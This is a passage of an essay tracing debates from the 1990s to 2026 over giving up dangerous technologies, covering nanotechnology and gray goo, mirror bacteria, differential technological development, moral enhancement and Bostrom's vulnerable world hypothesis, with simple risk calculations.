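In each case Freitas thought that defenders with equally good nanotechnology could win if they had prepared. Against gray dust, he designed a fleet of small machines that would drop from aircraft and sweep the air with fine nets. His figures therefore support Drexler's case for defence more than Joy's case for abstaining. In a world that had given up nanotechnology, people could see a slow attack coming for more than a year and have very little to stop it with. But the attacker would also have a harder job, because nobody else would have already developed most of the parts.

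He supported some relinquishment. He recommended an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that forage for themselves, along with satellites to look for unexplained heat and a long research programme on defences. He also thought that replicators able to eat many kinds of living matter were highly unlikely to arise by accident, because designing them would take a long, deliberate effort. That makes gray goo mainly a problem of malice, so the comparison with a careless child fits it badly.

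### Smalley and Drexler

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel prize in chemistry for discovering ball-shaped carbon molecules, argued that nobody could build an assembler. In 2001 he raised two problems. A molecular arm would need several fingers to control all the atoms involved in a reaction, but there would not be room for the fingers because they would be made of atoms too. The atoms being moved would also tend to stick to the fingers instead of coming off in the right place.

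Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, where they would react by ordinary chemistry, as they do with enzymes and ribosomes in living cells. When Chemical & Engineering News printed their exchange in December 2003, Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes can do precise chemistry. But he wrote that they work in water, and that the chemistry of life does not make steel or silicon chips. He said Drexler had to explain what would replace enzymes in dry machines that handled such materials. Drexler answered that mechanical positioning could direct the reactions without enzymes or water, and pointed to his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992).

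Neither man proved his case. Smalley's objection about fingers applied to a design that Drexler had not proposed. Living cells show that some kinds of molecular machine can copy themselves, but not that the particular machines Drexler wanted are possible. He relied on calculations, and the necessary reactions were largely untested. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or versatile such manufacturing might become, and recommended experiments.

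Smalley ended by accusing Drexler and his associates of having "scared our children". He wanted the public to know that the self-replicating mechanical nanobot would never exist. Scientists also had a practical reason to want the public to believe this. Pari Center's *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction* reports that professional nanotechnologists generally derided books like Drexler's and worried that inflated expectations would end in disappointed funders. In the same month as the exchange, President George W. Bush signed a law that authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years, hardly any of it for assemblers. These funding concerns don't make Smalley's chemistry wrong, but they are a reason not to treat the profession's scorn as independent evidence.

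### Factories without free-living replicators

In June 2004 Chris Phoenix and Drexler published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which changed the argument more than the quarrel with Smalley did. Drexler now said that large-scale molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines and could be "inherently safe" (*Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths*, 2004).

The idea is to fix the molecular machines in place inside a factory, which might sit on a desk. They cannot move about or feed themselves. They depend on purified chemicals, electricity and instructions from outside. Small machines make tiny parts, larger machines join these into bigger parts, and so on up to the finished product. Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's illustration that if each stage combined a thousand pieces, only ten stages would separate molecules from a car. (A thousand multiplied by itself ten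 times is 10<sup>30</sup>, which is more than the number of atoms in a car.)

Production could still grow exponentially, because one factory could make the parts for another. Machine shops already make tools for other machine shops, and nobody worries that the machines will start reproducing on their own.

Phoenix and Drexler concluded that governments can and should prohibit anything that resembles a dangerous free-living replicator. This is a form of relinquishment, but it gives up only a device that no manufacturer would need. In this case, it also answers von Neumann's argument that harmful technology can't be separated from useful technology, because the harmful and useful machines are different, even though engineers would use much of the same knowledge to build both.

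A safe factory could still make dangerous products. Phoenix and Drexler thought weapons would be easier to build than gray goo and would attract far more money, so they worried most about a military race. Their argument also doesn't answer Joy's fear that small groups would gain great destructive power. In the earlier inequality, safe factories greatly reduce the chance of accidental catastrophe but leave much of *p*, because people could still misuse their products.

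The public was still worried about gray goo. University of Toronto Magazine traces this partly to Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), in which swarms of tiny robots attack people. British newspapers reported in 2003 that Prince Charles was concerned about it. The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate, and in July 2004 they reported that they had found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future. They were more concerned about loose nanoparticles and nanotubes, which might be toxic in ways that larger pieces of the same material are not. They recommended that regulators treat these particles and tubes as new chemicals and that people avoid releasing them into the environment until more was known.

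### The technology that did not arrive

As of 2026, nobody is known to have built an assembler. Drexler had hoped for far more progress by now, and the 20 years that Joy allowed ended in 2020. Chemists can make simple molecular machines, and three of them won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester made a molecular machine that joins amino acids in a chosen order. It takes many hours to add each amino acid, while a ribosome in a cell adds several every second. Drexler's assemblers were supposed to perform a million operations a second. Physicists can move single atoms with scanning microscopes, but only slowly and on carefully prepared surfaces.

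Biologists have come closer to Drexler's first suggestion, made in 1981, of designing new proteins and using them to build better machines. Designing a protein that folds into a chosen shape is now fairly routine, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry for it. These proteins are useful mainly in medicine so far, and are a long way from a desktop factory. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed Drexler's kind of nanotechnology around 2015 and found only a few small groups working on it. The organisation was highly uncertain whether anyone could make self-replicating machines of the feared kind, and added that someone would have to design them deliberately. No large public programme to build an assembler seems to exist today.

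How much this should reassure people depends on how hard anyone tried to build assemblers. Suppose that in 2000 someone thought there was a 50% chance that assemblers were possible. If they also thought that possible assemblers had a 70% chance of arriving by 2026, the absence of any should lower their confidence that assemblers are possible to about 23%. If they gave only a 20% chance of arrival, because few people would work on the problem, their confidence should fall only to about 44%. The second assumption is closer to what happened. The absence of assemblers is therefore strong evidence against forecasts of quick success, but weak evidence on whether assemblers are possible, and no evidence on how dangerous they would be.

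Molecular nanotechnology's failure to arrive also does not show that relinquishment works. No government gave up the technology on the grounds that it was too dangerous. Fear of gray goo may have discouraged some research, because scientists wanted to distance themselves from the idea, and this would have achieved a little of what Joy wanted without a treaty. But the difficulty of the chemistry seems a more important reason that the technology did not arrive.

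The other technologies on Joy's list did advance, which makes it easier to estimate what would have been lost by giving them up. Genetic engineers produced most of the leading vaccines against Covid-19, and two of the most widely used ones deliver their genetic material in tiny drops of fat, which are nanotechnology in the ordinary sense. Estimates of the lives Covid vaccines saved range from about 2.5 million (up to 2024) to nearly 20 million (in the first year alone). Joy might have exempted vaccines, but in 2000 nobody could have known which research would lead to them. A limit on knowledge broad enough to stop an unknown danger would probably have stopped some of that research.

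A narrower proposal has since appeared in biology. The proteins and DNA of all known organisms have a particular handedness, like a left or right glove. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science against making "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would all have the opposite handedness. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants much as gray goo was supposed to. The scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells themselves, thought making mirror bacteria was at least a decade away. They proposed that nobody attempt it or fund the attempt unless strong evidence showed it to be safe.

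The proposal would still allow people to make individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs, so it gives up very little. Only a few laboratories could attempt to build a mirror cell, and no one has built one yet. These are about the best conditions anyone could hope for when giving up a technology. Keeping to the proposal will become harder if biologists learn to build ordinary cells from scratch, because most of what they learn would also help someone build a mirror cell.

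## What should come first: protection, artificial intelligence or wiser people, 1996 to 2014

Joy, Drexler and Freitas argued mainly about whether anyone should build dangerous machines and how to defend against them. Other writers were more concerned with what should be in place when such machines arrived. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence, Nick Bostrom wanted defences, and the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu wanted people themselves to be better.

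### Building the adult first

Yudkowsky now expects advanced AI to kill everyone, but as a teenager he wanted to build it as soon as possible. In *Re: The All-Purpose Nanite*, Yudkowsky (1996) warned other members of a futurist mailing list against careless talk that might lead to a United Nations ban on nanotechnology and AI. He argued that a ban would push the research into secrecy, which would make gray goo or a dictatorship armed with nanotechnology more likely. He added that six thousand more people died with each hour of delay. That was roughly the worldwide death rate from all causes at the time, so he was assuming the technology would prevent nearly every death.

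Three years later another member, Edwin Evans, suggested that a few governments could postpone disaster by banning assemblers, or even the microscopes that researchers used to study and move atoms, since the work took a lot of money and organisation. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Principle of Nonsuppression*, replied that frightened politicians who passed a law against nanotechnology would also pass laws against AI and genetic engineering, and only renegade states and criminals would carry on. A secret AI project would also have no outsiders to catch its mistakes. He admitted that he was "still running the numbers" and said that if his opponents got AI regulated, he might have to push for rules on nanotechnology himself.

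The history of bans partly supports him. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ weapons programme while a treaty outlawed it. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, adds that bans on recreational drugs drastically reduced scientific research on them, while criminals kept inventing new ones. The US government failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s because anyone could copy the code. But countries have largely kept to the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which few armies wanted. Sandberg concludes that bans tend to work when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when a single body makes and enforces the decision. Evans was therefore right to ask how much money and organisation nanotechnology required, though a ban was less likely to work because many people wanted the technology.

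Yudkowsky (1999), then 19, did not trust defence either. In *Re: Major Technologies*, he called active shields a "pipe dream". He thought they might stop malfunctioning assemblers but would always lose to military replicators. He expected nanotechnology to be less stable than nuclear deterrence because a country could prepare with less warning to its rivals and would gain more by striking first. Threatened nuclear powers might then attack before their rival was ready. He concluded that humanity's main hope was to build AI quickly, and he planned to run an open-source project on the scale of the Linux operating system. He thought keeping such an AI sane was "mostly a matter of not doing stupid things".

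If people are going to face the risk from AI anyway, there is a good argument for facing it before the risk from nanotechnology. A superintelligence might help people handle nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to make a superintelligence safe. Suppose AI carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and nanotechnology a 20% chance. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If AI comes first and then removes the danger from nanotechnology, the chance is 90%. Bostrom made much the same argument in 2002, when he recommended developing superintelligence early.

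However, the calculation assumes that hurrying does not make AI more dangerous. If a rushed AI had a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, building it first would give a 70% chance of survival, which is slightly worse than letting nanotechnology come first and taking more care. It also assumes that a superintelligence would help defenders more than attackers. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, points out that a superintelligence that helped attackers more would increase the danger from nanotechnology.

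In 2009 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described an extreme form of this position in *The Ethics of Creating Transformative Technologies*. On this view, humans are too ethically unreliable for the technologies they are developing, so they should soon build a benevolent AI, which Goertzel called an AI babysitter, to manage those technologies for them. He thought a peaceful, well-organised world would almost surely take a different approach, but that in the actual world many groups, some of them military, were already developing such technologies without coordination.

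This is the "loaded guns" argument with a machine as the parent. It avoids relying on officials or scientists who share everyone else's failings, but people still have to build the machine. If they are too careless to be trusted with powerful technologies, it is hard to see why they would be careful enough to build a machine that can take those technologies away from them.

### One careless seal

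In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) described how he came to hold these views. He grew up dividing people into the scientists and engineers who raised living standards and the opponents who had resisted smallpox vaccination and anaesthetics in childbirth. In 2008 he still thought he had been mostly right about the opponents and still distrusted regulators. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevented 5,000 casualties a year by keeping out harmful drugs, but caused 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good ones. Thalidomide malformed about 10,000 children worldwide but only 17 in the United States, where the government had not approved it. Yudkowsky's answer to this example was that people can see those victims but not the patients who die waiting for a drug that works.

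One of his readers objected that the estimate leaves out the useless and dangerous products that nobody submits because they would obviously fail. That is a good objection. The approval process may still be too slow, but the figures do not show that people would be better off without it.

Yudkowsky first lost some of his confidence in 1997 or 1998, when he heard other enthusiasts say that nanotechnology would be easy to manage. Some of them talked about unassailable walls of diamond. He replied that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon, and that people could not even secure computer networks, where they can observe and control every one and zero. During this debate he noticed for the first time that everyone might die. This hardly changed his existing plan to build AI as fast as possible, but it gave him a new reason to pursue it.

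As a boy he had often read a warning by the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle that the rules change once people leave Earth, and that someone in space who seals a pressure suit carelessly even once will die. The warning had not seemed important to him, because the main character in a novel doesn't usually die halfway through.

The warning explains why his evidence about drugs does not carry over to nanotechnology or AI. Regulators can learn from a bad drug because nearly everyone survives it. After thalidomide, the US Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked. When mistakes are limited like this, a hasty policy that saves ten people for each one it kills does well on average, but this averaging fails when a mistake could kill everyone. If each of a hundred technologies has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of surviving them all is only about 37%, however much good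 they do otherwise.

Another reader instead took the pressure suit to show that engineers should make suits that are very hard to seal carelessly. They should, but they learn how by testing suits that leak while nobody's life depends on them. So for a new technology, a lot depends on whether it can fail on a small scale first.

In later posts Yudkowsky explained that he had once assumed a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. In the early 2000s he came to believe that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have terrible aims. Before building a superintelligence, people would therefore have to solve what researchers now call alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. He still hoped to build one, once he had learned how to make it safe.

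### Protection before danger

In 2002 Bostrom made a more general proposal, differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones so that protection arrives first. He doubted that anyone could completely prevent a technology that promised large profits and needed no rare materials or big factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but with machines that copy themselves in the wild, a single violation might be fatal. He thought people could still influence how fast each technology developed, and perhaps which came first. In biology, for example, they could speed up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delay work on germs as weapons.

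He did not think this would always be enough. If some countries refused to restrict assemblers when nobody had a defence against them, he thought others should first try persuasion and then, as a last resort, force. He would have allowed an attack on a country that had not yet used violence. So his proposal still needs someone to act as the adult, at least in the worst cases.

Sandberg traces the idea of spreading defences back to the Mohists, ancient Chinese thinkers who tried to talk rulers out of aggression and taught threatened cities how to withstand a siege. He also notes that inventions could easily have come in a better order. Nothing obvious prevented people from developing vaccines before they crossed oceans. If they had, the peoples of the Americas might have escaped the epidemics that European ships brought.

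Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed imperfect bans too quickly. He compares them to the locks on his house, which would not stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He also suggests that public opposition, even without a legal ban, has blocked or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop.

His main objection is that people often cannot tell protective work from dangerous work. In the 1980s President Reagan proposed a defensive shield against long-range missiles, but a country behind such a shield has less reason to fear retaliation and might be more willing to strike first, and its rival might attack before the shield was finished. A government could vaccinate its own people against a disease and then release it on others. Some people see cooling the planet artificially as protection against climate change, while others fear it could disrupt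 the Indian monsoon and the food supply of a large part of humanity. Bostrom listed surveillance among the protective technologies, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk unless someone designs it very carefully.

Convergence Analysis, a research group, adds that the danger of one technology can change as people develop others. Nielsen gives safer aircraft and flame-retardant building materials as examples of clearly protective technologies, but asbestos is a flame-retardant building material that has killed a great many people.

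The objection is serious, but it does not make the principle useless. Masks, air filters and better hospital ventilation would help against nearly any airborne disease, natural or engineered, and unlike a missile shield, they give their owner little power over other people. Funders could give priority to this kind of protection. It would not cover every danger, since nobody has proposed a similarly harmless way to stop a hostile superintelligence.

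### How long to wait

Even when everyone agrees that a technology is dangerous, waiting for better protection leaves people exposed for longer to any other danger the technology would remove. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks, which helps to measure this added exposure. As EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains, a state risk accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth within twenty years than within ten. A step risk comes from making a transition, and taking longer over the transition does not in itself increase it.

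Suppose that a superintelligence carries a step risk of 10%, and that if all goes well it will end a state risk of 0.2% a year from other causes. Building it now gives a 90% chance of survival. If people wait 20 years, the chance that they survive the wait is 0.998<sup>20</sup>, or about 96.1%, so waiting costs about 3.9% in state risk. Whether this is worth paying depends on what they achieve in the meantime:

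- If they cut the step risk to 7%, the chance of survival is 0.961 × 0.93, or about 89.3%, so they would have done slightly better not to wait.
- If they cut it to 5%, the chance is about 91.3%, and waiting was worthwhile.

The two choices are equally good when the step risk falls to about 6.3%. More generally, if *h* is the state risk per year, *r*<sub>0</sub> the step risk now and *r*<sub>*t*</sub> the step risk after *t* years, waiting is better when

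(1 − *h*)<sup>*t*</sup>(1 − *r*<sub>*t*</sub>) > 1 − *r*<sub>0</sub>.

The answer depends heavily on *h*. At 0.02% a year, a 20-year wait is worthwhile if it brings the step risk below about 9.6%. At 1% a year, people have only an 82% chance of surviving the wait, so waiting is worse even if it removes the step risk. Nobody can reliably tell from the record since 1949 whether the yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.1% or 1%, and people know even less about how fast research would reduce the step risk. The example also assumes that the new technology would end the other dangers entirely. If it ended only half of the state risk, waiting would add about half as much risk.

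By 2014 Bostrom had become more cautious than he was in 2002. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his book, he judged the state risk of living without superintelligence to be low compared with the step risk of creating it. He therefore thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad. It would bring superintelligence sooner, let people build it with less understanding, and give a better chance to small projects, which he thought were less likely to care about safety.

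Kenzi Amodei objects in the same summary that the state risk may be higher than Bostrom thought. Astronomers can detect around 10<sup>22</sup> stars, yet nobody has seen any sign that a civilisation has spread from one of them. Some obstacle must make such expansion extremely rare. If that obstacle lies ahead of humanity, it is probably a disaster other than a superintelligence that destroys its makers and then colonises the galaxy, because people would be able to see that colonisation too. The disaster might strike before a civilisation builds such a machine.

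This argument is ingenious but weak. The obstacle may well lie in the past, for instance if life hardly ever begins. One reader replied that a machine could also destroy its makers and then never leave its planet. The empty sky is a reason to take unknown dangers somewhat more seriously, but it gives no figure to put into the inequality.

### Making people better

Persson and Savulescu wanted to change the children instead of the order of the guns. In 2008 they argued for moral enhancement, which means improving people's motives or moral judgement, by education or by biomedical means. Their argument went roughly as follows:

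1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress lets ever smaller groups, and eventually individuals, harm millions of people. Making people more intelligent would speed this up.
3. In a population of billions, a few people will want to do such harm unless humanity becomes much more moral.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale is not possible now and will not be possible soon.
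5. Therefore, scientific progress is in one respect for the worse until people find effective means of moral enhancement and use them.

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), Persson and Savulescu defended the claim that it is easier to do harm than to do good on the same scale. They argued that most of their readers could drive a car into a crowd on any day, but few would ever get the chance to save as many lives at once. A life depends on countless conditions and ends if any one of them fails. They also held that one person might make worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever, whereas nobody could guarantee that it would continue forever.

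The philosopher John Harris called the claim about saving lives "manifestly absurd". In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he pointed to Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in December 2009 overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. Persson and Savulescu replied that such opportunities to save lives are rare and that nobody can create them at will.

They seem to be right about opportunities, but the amount of harm also depends on how many people want to cause it. The World Health Organization estimates that vaccines prevent several million deaths a year, while murderers kill fewer than half a million people. Most people would rather help than kill, and laws restrain many of the rest. But if one person can kill everyone, the kindness of most people is no longer enough to make up for the cruelty of a few.

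Persson and Savulescu also thought human morality was out of date, because people evolved in small groups with simple tools that affected only their neighbours and the near future. *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* (2022) lists favouritism towards relatives, hostility to foreigners and neglect of future generations among the results they described. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they applied this to climate change. Limiting it requires people in rich countries to make sacrifices for distant strangers, many not yet born, and they doubted that voters in democracies would accept those sacrifices without becoming more altruistic.

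Their remedy suits climate change better than terrorism, because a modest improvement in most people would help. Preventing a catastrophe that one person can cause is much harder. In the earlier example, a million people could each cause a catastrophe, and the chance that at least one would was 63%. If a treatment cut each person's chance by 90%, the overall chance would fall to about 10%. But the people who most need a treatment for cruelty are probably the least likely to volunteer for it. If a tenth of the people avoided it, and half of the danger came from them, the overall chance would still be about 39%, even if the treatment worked perfectly on everyone else.

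This may be why Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2008 that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory. Someone would then have to decide what counts as moral and force it on everyone. Russell's story about the kindness injections raised the same problem.

No one has such a treatment either. In 2008 Persson and Savulescu admitted that biomedical moral enhancement was possible "only to a very small extent". They later discussed the hormone oxytocin, among other substances. Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported in 2005 that men who inhaled it were more willing to trust strangers with money, but a larger study in 2020 failed to reproduce the effect. Other experiments suggested that oxytocin mainly makes people favour their own group, which would make one of the problems worse.

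The bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton replied in 2010 that holding science back might itself be a serious danger. If scientists stop, they cannot find a biological way to make people more moral or develop new protection against disease and other threats. She thought Persson and Savulescu had exaggerated the risks of making people more intelligent and undervalued the benefits.

By 2011 they agreed with much of this. They suspected that technology had become harmful on the whole about half a century earlier, when people first gained the means to end worthwhile life on Earth. They also suspected that it would remain harmful until people could handle those means responsibly. But they denied ever proposing a halt. They wanted research to continue, with some of it directed at moral enhancement, because nobody could undo the existing dangers and moral enhancement would have to come from science.

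This applies Bostrom's principle to people, and it has the same weakness. Scientists who learned how to make people kinder would probably also learn how to make soldiers crueller or citizens more obedient.

### The freedom to fall

Harris also thought that moral enhancement might destroy freedom. He quoted the God of Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argued that freedom lies in the gap between knowing what is good and doing it, and that people who cannot do wrong deserve no credit for doing right.

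Persson and Savulescu answered with a dilemma. If people can be free even when earlier causes fully determine what they do, then a treatment that makes them do what they think is right more often does not take away their freedom. If people are free only because nothing fully determines their choices, then no treatment can work completely, and they keep the freedom to fall. In either case, enhanced people would act for the same reasons as the most moral people do now. Someone who finds it unthinkable to torture a child is no less free than someone who has to struggle against the temptation.

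Thomas Douglas, a philosopher whose work Harris had criticised, argues in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* that people may well have the capacity to be moral but often fail to use it, so there is still a reason to help them. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* (2017) argues that Harris is inconsistent about why the freedom to fall matters.

Persson and Savulescu tested the objection with an imaginary computer, the God Machine, which would predict people's decisions and block only decisions to commit atrocities. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they argue that it would leave people with extensive freedom, and that protecting the victims would justify the freedom it took away. This seems right, since prison also restricts freedom and few people object when it holds a murderer. But the machine doesn't make anyone better, because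 the would-be murderer keeps his motives. It is more like locking the gun cabinet than helping the child mature, and it raises the familiar question of who would control the lock.

Harris's practical doubts are stronger than his argument from freedom. He doubted that a drug could remove bad aversions without also removing good ones, such as the strong aversion people probably need to feel to someone who tortures the people they love. Racism, by contrast, usually rests partly on false beliefs, which education can correct. He argued that education, public disapproval and the law had reduced racism dramatically within a century, without biological treatment. He therefore preferred ordinary upbringing and anything that helps people think better, and he regarded greater intelligence as the best defence against disasters of every kind.

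His example is encouraging, though a century is a long time to wait if the means of mass killing are spreading now. Greater intelligence also helps people who want to do harm. But a kind engineer can still overlook a fatal flaw, so Harris was right that incompetence can be as dangerous as wickedness, as Persson and Savulescu conceded.

### Wisdom ahead of technology

Some writers hoped to make society wiser without changing anyone's biology. In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), the essayist Brian Tomasik argued that social science, philosophy and institutions for cooperation should advance faster than technology. He took the phrase "differential intellectual progress" from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who had extended Bostrom's principle from technology to ideas. Tomasik recommended broad education, public discussion of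 large questions, more sympathy for foreigners and better forecasting in government.

He asked his readers to imagine that people in the Middle Ages had quickly developed technology to the verge of general AI. Their ideas and institutions would have improved too, but less than they did over the actual centuries. He compared this to crystals, which have fewer defects when they grow slowly. He thought people with more time to adjust to one level of power would be better prepared for the next.

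Tomasik raised several objections himself. A growing economy may make people more tolerant and democratic, and more trade may give countries less reason to fight. Slower growth could even bring AI sooner if it led to wars in which governments spent heavily on military research. Conditions might also get worse while people waited for AI. He concluded that the overall effect of faster growth was unclear, and that one should ask how much wisdom people gain per unit of growth rather than per year.

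For example, suppose AI arrives when the world economy has doubled. At 2% growth a year that takes 35 years, and at 4% it takes about 18. Fast growth would leave people wiser when AI arrives only if it roughly doubled how much wisdom they gained each year. It might, but evidence that rich countries are wiser than poor ones would not be enough to show this, because the world would reach the same level of wealth either way.

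He also saw a danger that if only thoughtful people paused to reflect, they would have less influence over the result. If the United States slowed its technology and China did not, he guessed that the harm would be small compared with the benefit of slower progress worldwide, because the United States tended to set the pace in military technology and its rivals would feel less pressure to keep up. That was plausible in 2013, but the argument would fail if a rival used the pause to take the lead.

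Education may not make a society safe. In 1930 Germany had some of the best universities in the world and an outstanding philosophical tradition, and three years later the Nazis took power. Tomasik admitted that education speeds up technology as well as wisdom. He also noted that wiser people may still want incompatible things. His own main aim was to reduce suffering, and he probably opposed shelters that would help humanity recover from a near-extinction, because the survivors might go on to spread suffering through space. Most people would regard building such shelters as a sign of maturity. So even a society with plenty of time to reflect might not agree on how to use its wisdom.

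### The deaths from waiting

All these proposals for slowing down have to answer the charge that delay kills people. In *Why safety is not safe* (2009), a blogger called rwallace wrote that more than fifty million people died every year for lack of more advanced technology, most of them in appalling suffering. He thought that people evolved to notice violent threats, such as leopards and enemy tribesmen, but not slow ones they could do nothing about. He concluded that they find the dangers of progress vivid, even when these are imaginary, and hardly notice the dangers of going without it.

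His figure is far too high as an estimate of the deaths caused by a delay, because it includes nearly all deaths from any cause. Many of those people could have lived longer if they had been able to get existing vaccines, clean water or medicines, and faster research would not have helped them much. Others died of old age, which no technology expected at the time was likely to prevent.

Even so, the figure can be compared with the benefits of caution. The world had about 6.8 billion people in 2009. If a new technology really could have prevented 55 million deaths a year, a year's delay would have had to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many of the people then alive. If it could have prevented only one million, about 0.015 percentage points would have been enough. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a long delay for a much smaller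 reduction.

Bostrom recognised that speed looks more attractive to someone who cares only about people already alive, since most of them will die within a century unless advanced technology saves them. *Superintelligence 27* adds that once people have a reasonable chance of living very long lives anyway, they have much more to lose in a catastrophe, so even someone who ignores future generations should become cautious again.

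Rwallace's deeper fear was that progress might stop for good. In the early fifteenth century, Chinese fleets under Admiral Zheng He reached East Africa in ships arguably better than any in Europe. By the sixteenth century the fleets had vanished, for political reasons that historians still dispute. Rwallace thought Europe escaped a similar fate because it was divided into many states. When one civilisation faltered, another had always carried on, but Rwallace feared that globalisation might soon leave no other to do so. Sandberg advises caution about the Chinese case because historians disagree about what the restrictions on sea trade covered, how long they lasted and what effect they had.

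A reader of rwallace's essay replied that people should hurry if permanent stagnation is more likely than a technological catastrophe, and be careful if it is less likely. That is true, but both probabilities depend on how a pause is arranged. The biologists who paused gene splicing in 1974 agreed on new rules within a year and went back to work. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, soon after the Chernobyl accident, closed its last reactors in 1990, and has not operated one since. Other countries kept building reactors, so the knowledge survived and Italy could still return to nuclear power. Relinquishment would require a worldwide ban, which would leave no one to keep the knowledge in use.

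## Whether more technology means more danger: the vulnerable world and the growth models, 2019 to 2026

Most people who had earlier argued for holding technology back blamed human judgement in general. In 2019 Nick Bostrom argued that an invention could wreck civilisation even if nearly everyone were sensible, because a few people are not and no institution can reliably stop them. Around the same time, some economists began to model how faster progress might make people safer.

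### The urn and the easy bomb

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared inventing to drawing balls from a large urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thought people had avoided one by luck, since they had not been especially careful.

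His main example is a world in which nuclear bombs are easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but in this world anyone can cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, and Leo Szilard realises this in 1933. Szilard could not persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the US government closed the physics departments, physicists would speculate about the reason, and some would guess correctly.

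After losing a few cities, governments might have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries, with constant police raids and executions on the spot. Bostrom called this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb, and the danger returns once people relearn how to make glass.

The hypothesis itself is more general. If technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means a disaster at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population, or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share. The default condition has three features:

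- States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have very varied motives. Many follow their own interests, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

This argument does not require people in general to be immature. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, there are about 8,000 such people in the world.

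Bostrom regarded the hypothesis as an open question, though he thought it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Four ways for a technology to be dangerous

The easy bomb would let individuals cause mass destruction. Whether such a technology would devastate civilisation depends on how easy it is to use and how much damage each use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a disease that killed billions, Bostrom thought civilisation would probably last only a few years, because groups such as Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda have already sought such weapons.

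A technology can also give sane governments a reason to attack. If missile submarines had been easy to track during the Cold War, and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first might have escaped almost unharmed. Each government would then have had to worry that the other was about to strike, even if neither wanted a war.

Sometimes the danger comes from many people each doing a little damage. Bostrom imagined a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that emissions would warm the planet by 15 or 20°C by the end of the century instead of about 3°C. No single driver or factory owner could cause that disaster alone, and none would have much reason to cut their emissions.

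Finally, careful people can be unlucky. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues correctly calculated that it would not. But in 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release about 6 megatons, and it released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not react. If the atmosphere had been flammable and the earlier calculation had contained a similar mistake, life on Earth would have ended in 1945.

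Making people more mature would help with some of these dangers much more than others. Two superpowers that felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do would have little reason to fear a surprise attack. But moral improvement would do little against the easy bomb. Bostrom estimated that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a disaster would require. It might take thousands who can each kill a million people, or one who can kill everyone. If the required number is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of three to six powers of ten, halving the number of attackers moves it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, a twentieth to a tenth of the range. This is another reason to doubt that moral enhancement, as Persson and Savulescu proposed it, would prevent catastrophes that one person can cause.

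### Watching everyone

Bostrom rejected a general halt to technology. It would require stopping nearly all inventive activity, and he thought permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he favoured giving up particular lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for making bombs easier to build.

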